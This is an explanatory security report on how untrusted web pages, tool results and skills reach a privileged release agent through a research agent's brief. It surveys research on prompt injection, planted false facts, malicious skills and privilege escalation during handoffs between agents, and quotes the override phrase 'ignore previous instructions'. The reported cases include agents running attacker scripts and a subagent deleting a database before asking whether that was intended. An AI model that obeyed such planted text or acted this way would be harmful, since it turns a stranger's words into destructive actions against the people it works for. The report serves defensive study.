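# Trust boundary collapse between a research agent and a release agent

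## The pipeline, the attacker and the basic terms

Trust boundary collapse is a security failure in which data crosses from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted part, with nothing in between that can block it. It is a particular danger when two AI agents share a job. One agent reads web pages, tool results and other outside material and writes up its findings. The other acts on the write-up, with access to a project's files, commands and publishing credentials. Anyone who can influence what the first agent reads may then be able to influence what the second agent does.

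Suppose a software team builds a product on a networking library that other people maintain. Before its next release, the team asks a *research agent* which version of the library to adopt. The agent has web search, a tool that queries the package registry (the public index from which developers download libraries), and an add-on for reading changelogs (the lists of changes that maintainers publish with each version). After researching the question, it writes a *brief*, a message containing its findings and a recommendation.

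The brief goes to a *release agent*, which can edit every file in the project, run shell commands and publish the finished product. It publishes with the team's publishing token, a secret string that the registry accepts as proof of the team's identity. The team has also written in the agent's standing instructions that all findings in the brief are verified, but no step of the pipeline checks this.

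The example is a composite of ordinary parts, not a reported system. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline, built for testing, in which a Researcher passes material to a Validator, whose approval goes to an Executor that can change real records.

### Agents, harnesses and messages

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and act on the results. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, "models using tools in a loop". The model only produces text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

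*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and queries the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. So a web page that the research agent opens becomes part of the input to its next step.

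The *context window* is the most text a model can handle in one query, including its own output. It is measured in tokens, which here are word fragments, not the publishing token. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. A long investigation can use up the window.

The harness labels each piece of text in the prompt by the type of message it belongs to. A *system message*, or system prompt, holds the developer's standing instructions, a *user message* holds the request, and a *tool message* holds whatever a tool returned. The label also indicates how much weight the model should give the text, called its *instruction level*.

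A *skill* is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The add-on in the example is a skill that might explain where maintainers usually record breaking changes and supply a script to extract them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats skills as part of a growing supply of third-party extensions that operate inside the agent's own trust domain. The *workspace* is the project's files and the commands and credentials usable from there. For the release agent, that includes the source code, the shell and the publishing token.

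### Why teams split the work

One agent could do the whole job, but teams have fair reasons for using two. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, sets out the usual ones. One is that a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with material that no longer matters. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order and takes in more than 2,000 tokens of order history. A separate lookup agent can read all of that and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs. Changelogs and forum threads are similarly bulky, and the release agent may need only a paragraph from them.

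Specialisation helps too. According to the guide, an agent with a large set of tools, often 20 or more, struggles to pick the right one, and some tasks need instructions that conflict when given to a single agent. Research in particular seems to benefit from being divided among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several search agents under it outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. The evaluation used models from 2025 and measured searching, not releasing software.

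Anthropic's guide says that dividing work among several agents takes 3 to 10 times as many tokens as giving an equivalent task to one agent, and warns that context is lost at each handoff. By October 2026, Anthropic was advising developers on when to fold subagents (helpers that a main agent starts) back into the main loop, because using fewer of them can improve quality and cut cost.

For security, though, the hope in using two agents is that the one reading strangers' text cannot publish anything, while the one that can publish never opens a web page. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a similarly restricted helper called Explore, which according to Anthropic's documentation has read-only tools and cannot write or edit files. The benefit the documentation mentions is keeping exploration results out of the main context, but the restriction also helps security, because Explore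 has no tool for carrying out a planted instruction to overwrite a file.

The same holds in the running example. An attacker who takes over the research agent completely still has no access to the team's shell and no publishing token, but does get the brief.

### Trust boundaries and integrity

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Web text crosses one when it enters the research agent. The brief crosses another at the handoff, because the release agent can do things that the research agent cannot. A trust boundary protects the system only if a check there can reject data, and it has collapsed when no check can.

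Data keeps its *confidentiality* as long as no unauthorized party sees it, and its *integrity* as long as no unauthorized party influences its content. The two properties are easy to confuse here. The brief may lack integrity even if it contains no secrets.

Attackers usually damage an agent's integrity through *indirect prompt injection*. They plant instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that web page text invisible to human visitors could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker needs no access to the model or the conversation and only has to place text in a source that the system is likely to retrieve. Greshake and colleagues attribute the weakness to retrieval blurring the line between data and instructions.

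Chen and colleagues open with an imagined case in which both properties fail. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, the reports that users file against a software project, and to update the documentation. One issue contains instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the directory that holds the project's version history. The agent does all of this with the developer's privileges, and the logs show a series of normal-looking tool calls. Confidentiality is lost when the agent sends out the credentials. Integrity is lost first when a stranger's text determines the agent's actions, and again when the agent deletes the version history.

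Integrity is the harder property to define at the handoff, because the team wants web pages to influence the brief. If the maintainers report in their release notes that the newest version has a memory leak, that should change the recommendation. But whoever writes a page has no right to decide what commands run on the team's machines, and a single sentence in a free-prose brief can contain both a fact and a command.

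### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their authority on behalf of strangers long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) was stored in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so Hardy and his colleagues gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

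The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm.

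Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to name files there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use.

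A *confused deputy* is a program tricked by a less privileged party into misusing its authority. The trick works because the program has *ambient authority*, a term Hardy's essay does not use. A program has ambient authority if it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on the program's own permissions, regardless of where the request came from. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to that file.

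In the running example the deputy is the release agent. Say that a web page about the new library version includes a line telling everyone who upgrades to run a setup script from a certain address first. The research agent lists this in the brief as an upgrade step, and the release agent runs the script in a shell from which the publishing token is readable. The page's author had no right to run anything on the team's machines. The release agent did, and it used that right for the author. (The research agent was fooled as well, but it had little authority to misuse.)

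*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's two masters to coding agents. One master is the human operator who installed the agent, and the other is whichever remote file or tool description the agent last retrieved. The shell command does not record which master it serves. The shell confirms that the release agent may run commands, and the registry confirms that the token is valid.

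*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between an agent and Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its chain of authority runs through people, operators, subagents and outside services. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool result instead of as an explicit call to a program. The third difference seems to make Hardy's solution hardest to reuse, because his compiler received the file name in a known slot, where a capability could have replaced it, and a brief in free prose has no such slot.

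An agent's probabilistic behaviour can help as well as hurt, because the agent may notice that a request is odd and decline it, which Tymshare's compiler could never have done. Still, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates language models as particularly susceptible because their training generally does not teach them to question the user's authority.

### What the attacker can do

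A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here can write either one web page that the research agent will read, one tool result or one skill. The attacker has no access to the team's request, the two models or their system prompts, and can get the team's credentials only if an agent gives them away. These are modest capabilities, since putting up a web page requires no break-in. Greshake and colleagues note that ordinary search-engine optimisation can make such a page more likely to be retrieved.

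Safin and colleagues tried two attacks on their pipeline, the first of which assumes a much stronger attacker than this report does. In that attack, they replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that forged approvals, so the attacker was already inside the pipeline. With the authorisation checks switched off, every unsafe task went through. The second attack was closer to the running example. The Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the Validator reasoned over the resulting summary without knowing its source. The Validator treated the fake approval as suspicious and rejected every unsafe task, even with the checks off, but it also rejected about 59% of the legitimate tasks.

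This is decent evidence that a planted-text attack can fail and still stop good work from getting done. But a single model played both the Researcher and the Validator, and all the planted text was of one kind, so the result does little to show that planted text is harmless.

The findings can also be wrong without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention search chatbots that made factual mistakes and cited one another's errors without being attacked. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank well in search, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. In the running example, the research agent might misread a changelog and report that a version fixes a fault it actually introduces. The release agent would then adopt that version and publish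 the product with the same authority as before. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would pass the brief because it contains none.

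## Why web pages, tool results and skills are untrusted in different ways

In the running example, the research agent reads web pages, results from the package-registry tool, and the changelog skill. Strangers can get text into all three, but by different routes, and the text from each would have to be checked against something different. It also matters whether the stranger plants a command or a false statement.

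### Planted commands and planted false facts

A *planted command* is text meant to make an agent do something, such as "run this script before upgrading". A *planted false fact* is an untrue statement with no instruction in it, such as "version 3.1 is the patched one".

Suppose the networking library has a known security hole, which the maintainers fixed in version 3.2, and an attacker wants the team's product to ship with the hole. If the attacker plants a command, the release agent runs the attacker's script, as before. The attacker can instead plant a false fact by writing on a forum that version 3.1 is the patched one. The research agent then recommends 3.1, and the release agent changes the version number in the project's files, installs the library, builds the product and publishes it with the team's token. The team built the release agent to do all of this, and the attacker can now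 exploit the hole in every customer's copy.

No filter removes every planted command and nothing else, and Google describes indirect prompt injection as not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. Even a perfect filter would delete only the line about the script and leave the false sentence about version 3.1. That sentence has the same form as the true sentence "version 3.2 is the patched one", and telling them apart requires information about the library that a filter for commands doesn't have.

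Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing such a filter. A *deep research agent* searches the web over many rounds and writes a long report with citations. The researchers built an offline collection of web pages about 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented models of each. One model led on three of the four buying criteria, so there was a right answer. The attacker could add three pages to the collection and wanted the third-best model to come first.

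In the promotion attack, the three pages praised the target as the best model overall. A variant added a sentence to each page instructing AI assistants to rank the target first. In *agenda seeding*, the pages contained no instructions. One was a buying guide that introduced an invented measure of quality (such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations) without mentioning the target. The other two reported that the target was far ahead on that measure.

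The researchers ran each attack on three language models, once with 18 ordinary pages per product and once with six. Without an attack, the agent chose the right model every time. The table gives the share of runs in which it put the attacker's model first.

| Attack | 18 ordinary pages | 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion plus a planted command | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

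Luo and colleagues then added a detector, a language model that discarded any page containing commands aimed at an AI. In this small test it matched the perfect filter, discarding every page with a planted command and no harmless ones. But it made no difference to agenda seeding. Across two of the models, the attacker's product came first in 20% of runs both with and without the detector.

The promotion attack also used a false claim, and it mostly failed because the ordinary pages contradicted it. So a false fact that gets past a filter can still fail if other material the agent reads contradicts it. "Version 3.1 is the patched one" might go uncontradicted, since few people write about the patch history of a single library. The experiment used generated pages and a simple agent that searched three times, and Luo and colleagues present it as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an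 estimate of its success rate on real products.

### Web pages

Anyone can put up a web page, but whether the research agent reads it depends on its search ranking. Instead of trying to get a new page ranked, an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well. *WARP*, an attack from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), does this. It relies on a page's *recurrence*, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. If an agent retrieves the same Reddit thread for six out of ten questions about a networking library, the thread's recurrence is 0.6, and one comment there could influence the answers to all six.

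Luo and colleagues report that a WARP edit of about 13 words reached three open-source research agents in 57% to 76% of simulated runs, and that 38% to 51% of the reports cited the edited page. WARP's developers studied only which pages the commercial research products from OpenAI and Google retrieve and cite, and did not attack those products.

Web pages are hard to check because there is little to compare them with. Nobody holds an official version of a forum comment, for example, and the same attacker may have written the other pages used for comparison. Luo and colleagues tried a defence that flagged evidence the agent had found by following up a concept mentioned on only one site. It reduced the success rate of agenda seeding from 20% to 15%. When the attacker introduced the invented measure on a second site, the defence had almost no effect (18.8% without it, 17.5% with it).

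A person who opens the cited page may not see the planted text either, because websites can detect requests from agents and serve them a different version of the page, a trick called *cloaking*. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies on the security of research and search agents and found none on cloaking.

Planted commands are already on the open web, though they are rare and mostly crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After they reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Searches of two indexes of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

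Site operators planted 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, while comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.8%. Many operators were trying to protect their content from AI systems or to detect bots. About 70% of the injections were in page code that browsers do not display.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A harness that converts a page to plain text may therefore remove cues that help the model ignore a planted command.

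Google also searched Common Crawl, a web archive that leaves out most social media. It used typical phrases to find candidates, its Gemini model to classify them and people to check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data, and some pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to succeed and rated the attacks as unsophisticated overall. It reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not give the underlying counts.

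Both searches looked for phrases typical of commands. A page falsely claiming that version 3.1 is patched would contain none of these phrases, so neither study can estimate how common planted false facts are.

### Tool results

A tool can work properly and still return an attacker's words, even though its results can seem more dependable than a web page because the team chose the tool and knows its interface. For example, when the research agent queries the package registry, the reply might have separate fields for the upload date and description. The registry records the date itself, but whoever uploaded the package wrote the description. Similarly, a tool that lists GitHub issues returns issue numbers that GitHub assigned and titles that any user could have written.

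The harness can check some fields, such as a version number, by testing the format and querying the registry to confirm that the version exists. It cannot verify a claim in the description that 3.1 closes the security hole, because the registry can confirm only that the uploader wrote it.

If the model receives the whole reply as one stretch of text, it may not distinguish the registry's own records from the uploader's claims. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data. It describes attacks in which planted data, with no planted instruction, leads an agent to take actions its user did not intend. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had vulnerabilities to these attacks that allowed attackers to run code remotely or attack the software supply chain, according to the paper.

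Tools also bring in text before anyone uses them, because the harness gives the model each tool's name and description to help it choose between them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists instructions planted in that text as a separate attack. A team can at least compare a tool's description with the copy it approved. The team has less protection if an attacker takes over the server behind the tool, and none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested an attacker with that much control.

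### Skills

The research agent has a skill because someone on the team installed it, and the agent can load it again in later tasks. The skill's author may be a stranger, since people get skills from marketplaces, code repositories, forums and copied snippets. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 157 malicious skills in circulation.

The usual rule is to treat web pages and tool results as data, which means using the information and ignoring any instructions. That rule would make a skill useless. The team installed the changelog skill so that the agent would follow its instructions and run its extraction script. A filter for planted commands would have to identify which of the skill's many commands the team would have approved.

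Skills can contain false claims too. Suppose the changelog skill lists "hardening" as the maintainers' label for every security fix, when they use the word for something else. The research agent could then misread every changelog it processes, including genuine ones from the maintainers' site.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) measured how often agents carry out the harmful steps in a malicious skill. The benchmark has 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. The user's request is always ordinary, such as editing a document or setting up an integration. Ten of the malicious tasks came from unsafe skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. Each agent worked in a sandbox with fake credentials. An attack counted as successful only if the run matched a signal the researchers had specified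 beforehand.

With a minimal set of tools, Kimi K2.6 carried out the attack in 75 of the 91 tasks, GLM 5.1 in 73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17. The harness made a large difference. When Sonnet 4.6 ran inside Claude Code, it blocked 56 attacks instead of 30 but also carried out 33 instead of 17, because it reached the malicious step in more of the tasks. (These models are from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since replaced several of them.) The agents tended to do better when a skill contained hidden or encoded instructions and worse when the attack looked like routine setup, as a change to a configuration file or the instruction "Run this script before upgrading" does.

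Scanning skills before installing them would have caught some of these attacks. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the 91 malicious skills, and the best scanner from earlier research flagged 50. A language model using a prompt written by Zhuang and colleagues flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless skills. They had constructed most of the attacks themselves, so their scanner might do worse on other people's. They also chose the attacks to cover 16 kinds of harm evenly, so their results do not show how common malicious skills are in marketplaces.

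Wang and colleagues studied the harness rather than the model. They ran deepseek-v4-flash in 11 open-source agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses. Their system, TrustProbe, first analyses a framework's source code for routes by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as a shell command or a file write. It then generates a plausible skill for each route and inserts a unique marker string called a *canary*. If the canary appears in the operation's input, the skill's author can control that input. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if they also confirmed a harmful effect, such as disclosing a file.

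TrustProbe examined 1,566 routes and found 104 vulnerabilities, 49 of which let a skill's author choose a command for the agent to run. Eight of the frameworks, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, have settings that require approval for certain actions. Under the strictest settings that allowed unattended runs, 31 of the 89 attacks still worked, either because the route never went through the approval check or because the policy did not cover the operation.

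It is debatable whether all 104 are flaws. In Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw example, the user asked the agent only to use the skill and follow its instructions, and the agent ran a command that the skill supplied. One could argue that skills exist for this purpose. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which text from a skill may reach a sensitive operation only if the harness has validated it for that operation, the user has consented to that type of use, or a record of the text's origin is still available where the harness enforces permissions.

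Of 104 attacks that worked as installed skills, only 33 worked when the researchers pasted the same text into a user's message. Installation seems to give the text extra authority, partly because of the instruction level at which harnesses load skills. The real gap may be smaller, because agents vary from run to run and some of the 104 attacks might have failed if the installed skills had been tested again.

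Ordinary skills use these routes too. In 2,963 test runs with 633 real skills, 743 runs (25.1%) used one of the vulnerable routes. Using these routes does not make a skill malicious, but an attacker could exploit them. The researchers turned 15 of the skills into working attacks with small edits.

The team can compare a skill with its stated purpose. For instance, a skill that reads changelogs doesn't need cloud credentials. The team can also compare each update with the last reviewed version. Both comparisons can miss harm that appears only when the skill's instructions, its script and the files the script leaves for a later stage are used together.

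### When the reader of the report is another agent

Text from any of these inputs can end up in the brief. Luo and colleagues identify five trust boundaries around a deep research agent. The last separates the report from the people or agents that use it. They observe that readers often take such reports directly as research conclusions.

Citations can make a planted claim look more credible. In the running example, the brief might state that version 3.1 is patched and link to the forum thread. Checking the citation would not help, because the thread does contain the claim. Luo and colleagues call this *citation laundering* and note that a long report may surround one bad citation with dozens of good ones. If someone publishes the report, other research agents may find and cite it.

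Some recent research agents can also send emails, fill in forms or write code, and Luo and colleagues expect unreliable reports from such agents to lead to unsafe actions. Their experiment measured which product the report ranked first. No second agent acted on the recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether unsafe actions would follow.

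## How the handoff turns untrusted text into instructions

The research agent reads the text as the contents of a web page. When it hands its findings to the release agent to act on, the release agent receives the same text as a request from its user.

### From web page to user message

Suppose, as before, that a page about the new library version includes a line telling users to run a setup script before upgrading. The line reaches the release agent in four steps.

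1. The research agent asks to open the page. The harness fetches it and adds the text to the research agent's prompt as a tool message, next to the tool call that contains the page's address.
2. The research agent writes the brief. It restates the upgrade notes in its own words, and the setup script becomes the first item in a list of upgrade steps.
3. The harness starts a conversation for the release agent. It puts the team's standing instructions in the system message and the brief in the user message.
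4. The release agent reads what appears to be its user's request, and the request includes running a script.

In the second step, the line loses its *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it. In the third, it moves from a tool message to a user message, which has a higher rank. Either change can happen without the other. If the research agent had cited the page, the brief would have kept the source but still arrived as a user message. Delivering the brief as a tool result would have kept its rank low, but the source would still be missing.

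None of the usual message types is meant for messages from another agent. The user message is the natural place for the harness to put the brief because developers normally put the task there.

The research agent can weaken an attack or strengthen it by restating the text. It might leave the script out because it looks irrelevant or suspicious. But if it keeps the script, the release agent sees an ordinary upgrade step without the signs of an attack that were on the page, such as invisible text or an abrupt change of subject.

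The research agent can also turn a planted false fact into an instruction. If it treats the forum comment about version 3.1 as true, it recommends adopting that version, and the release agent receives the recommendation as a request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about rank

Developers train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of message types. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked type.

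The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages (which would include the team's standing instructions), user messages, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool messages, the model's own messages, and text in quotation marks or a data format such as JSON have no authority of their own. The model should use such text as information and ignore any instructions in it, unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

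Under these rules, the brief has no authority in the research agent's conversation, where it is the model's own output, but the release agent should generally follow it because it receives the same words as unquoted text in a user message.

OpenAI anticipates part of this problem in a document that describes the user role as being for input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the origin of an instruction is unclear, for example because the user may have pasted in text without reading it, the model should ask for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences. In one example, a user asks the model to follow the security steps on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and check with the user.

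The model in that example knows that it is reading a wiki page. A release agent that received the same steps in a brief would not. It also couldn't apply OpenAI's advice to trust an instruction file in the current project more than a random web page, because the brief may combine steps from both in a single list. The application assigns each message its role, and the model has no means of correcting a wrong one. (The company also acknowledges that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes.)

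OpenAI strongly advises developers to mark untrusted text as such. If the team delivers the whole brief in a marked block, the release agent should ignore all the instructions in it, including the legitimate upgrade steps, unless its standing instructions tell it to follow the brief. If they do, the planted step regains its authority along with the legitimate ones.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude models, has a similar rule that Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands it must obey. Under the same document, a Claude model that directs others as subagents has the authority of a user or an operator (the business that deploys the model) over them, but the output they return counts only as information.

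The brief's authority can depend on which agent called the other. If the release agent starts the research agent as a helper, the brief comes back as information, but if the research agent directs the release agent, the brief has a user's authority. The pipeline in the running example is harder to classify because the harness passes the brief along and neither agent directs the other. But Anthropic assigns authority by a party's role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so a Claude model that finds the brief in its user message would probably treat it as a user's request.

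### A definition of escalation

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, define this rise in rank precisely and test whether attackers can exploit it. They sort the instructions and data in a prompt into three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

The system-effective level covers system messages, developer messages and anything else that the harness places above the user's request. For a piece of content c, P(c) is the *origin level*, at which c first enters the agent, and P_har(c) is the level that the harness gives c in a later prompt. *Instruction privilege escalation* has occurred if

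P_har(c) > P(c)

For the line about the setup script, P(c) is tool and P_har(c) is user, so the handoff escalates the line. It does so even if the release agent declines to run the script, because escalation is defined only by rank.

The origin level depends on how the harness first presents a text, not on who wrote it. A README file (a project's introductory notes) enters at the tool level when a file-reading tool returns it, while the body of a skill enters at the user level when the agent invokes the skill. So if a stranger wrote the changelog skill, the stranger's instructions start at the user level. Passing them on in the brief is not an escalation under this definition, but it is just as dangerous to the team.

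He and colleagues give two reasons why the rank affects a model's behavior. Developers deliberately train models to respect it. Ordinary training data also contains many logged conversations in which the assistant does what the system and user messages ask, so a model would learn to do the same even without that training.

### Testing escalation in six coding harnesses

He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses, each with one model. The agent's task was always to set up and launch a harmless to-do application, and the attacker controlled some of the files in the project. The attacker had 13 objectives, such as stealing a service's access key, deleting the application's database and adding a login key for remote access. The harmful code was in plain Python, so the model could open the file and see what the code did.

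As a baseline, the researchers tried three older attacks in which the planted instruction stayed in a project file and therefore remained at the tool level. One presented the harmful script as a required security check, another imitated the model's own reasoning, and the third imitated the formatting of a user message. Each method had 10 attempts. When the agents could act without review, the attacks succeeded in 16 of the 234 combinations of harness, objective and method, and 14 of those were on Gemini CLI.

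In the new attack, the planted text led the main agent to delegate a setup step to a subagent, and the harness delivered that step to the subagent as a user message. The attack achieved all 13 objectives on every harness. The table shows the results without review.

| Harness and model | Objectives achieved by the best older attack | Objectives achieved through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
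|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |

Most failed attempts failed because the main agent never delegated the step. Once escalation occurred, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Three of the harnesses offer automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks each action. It prevented none of the 13 objectives on those harnesses because the reviewer relied on the same wrong labels.

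The attacker in the running example could skip the hardest part of this attack, getting the main agent to pass the step on. Claude Code's main agent did so in only about a third of attempts. A research agent hands over a brief every time, so the attacker only has to get the line into the brief.

Subagents sometimes inspected the script and asked the user for confirmation, mainly on Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, but more often they ran it straight away. In one run, a Claude Code subagent ran the script and only afterwards warned that it had deleted the database and asked whether that was intended.

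Harnesses can give a text more authority without any delegation. Some let an agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later insert the saved text into the prompt as a user message. He et al. tested four such routes across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives through each route.

### One request, two outcomes

Two of the runs, both with GPT-5.5 in Codex, show the effect of delegation on a single request. A project file contained a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine, which was obvious from the server's source code. In one run, the main agent inspected the code, recognised the danger and refused. In the other, the main agent passed the request to a subagent, which received it as a user message and started the server.

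He and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the change in message type. That is plausible, but the subagent also started with a fresh prompt. It had not seen the file that the request came from, and it ran the server script directly, whereas the main agent had inspected the code first. So the two runs can't separate the effect of the higher rank from the effect of the missing context. A third run that gave the request as a tool result to a subagent with an equally fresh prompt would help separate them. The distinction may matter little to a team with a pipeline like the one in the example, since its handoff makes both changes at once.

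### How far the results go

The attack was less reliable than its score of 13 out of 13 suggests, because the researchers allowed up to 10 attempts at each objective and counted it as achieved if one worked. The rates per attempt are more informative, but they come from only 13 attempts on Codex and about 41 on Claude Code. The researchers also seem to have stopped at the first success, which would push the rates up somewhat because every series of attempts would end with a success.

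The comparison with the older attacks is also uneven, because the attacks differed in wording as well as rank. Two of the older attacks relied on forged reasoning or fake formatting, which the models often recognised as attacks. The researchers also adapted the delegation attack to the model, giving Claude Code a less direct version because Opus was more likely to scrutinise an explicit instruction to delegate. Some of the gap between 0 and 13 could therefore come from better-chosen wording. A plain request to run the script, left in a project file, would have been a fairer baseline.

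The experiment also tested relabelling without summarising, since the main agent passed the command on unchanged. The research agent in the running example writes a brief in its own words. The fake approval that Safin and colleagues planted did pass through a summary and failed, but a fake approval may be easier to doubt than a routine setup step.

The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. One citation is still a placeholder, and one secondary success rate is 70.0% in the text but 72.2% in a table. These errors don't affect the main results, but independent replication would be valuable.

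### Earlier experiments on trust between agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) reports attacks on three open-source agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The basic attack used a file containing a fake error message. One agent opened the file and reported the error to the orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents. The orchestrator then had another agent run the attacker's code to get past the error.

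Multi-agent systems ran code from malicious web pages 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. Injection attacks from earlier research almost never got code to run on the same systems. The attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent, which Triedman and colleagues describe as laundering.

In this attack, the hostile text passed from a helper to the orchestrator. Anthropic's rule would treat a helper's output as information rather than instructions, but that alone might not have stopped the attack. The fake error was a false statement about the file, and an orchestrator that believed this statement could decide on its own to run the code. Having the release agent call the research agent as a helper would leave the same weakness.

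A refusal by one agent did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce a harmful script. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) compared three ways of getting 18 models to install the same malware. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in any of up to 18 runs. Seventeen models were vulnerable when the instructions were in the user's prompt, including five that had recognised the request as malicious. Fifteen were vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document they retrieved. All 18 were vulnerable when another agent made the request, including the three that had resisted the hidden instructions (Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models).

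Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their set-up allows a simpler explanation. The agent with terminal access existed only to carry out the other agent's instructions, and it received the command without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document. If the command also arrived as a user message, the model may not have been able to tell that it came from another agent.

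Those models are now more than a year old. Most of the newer models that He and colleagues tested resisted planted text in files, although the attacks differed from those of 2025. The resistance mostly disappeared when the harness presented the attacker's command as a user message.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

TechRepublic reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that GPT-5.6, a later model than the one in the Codex experiment, showed improved resistance to direct prompt injection in OpenAI's tests. The danger might fade as models get better at resisting injection.

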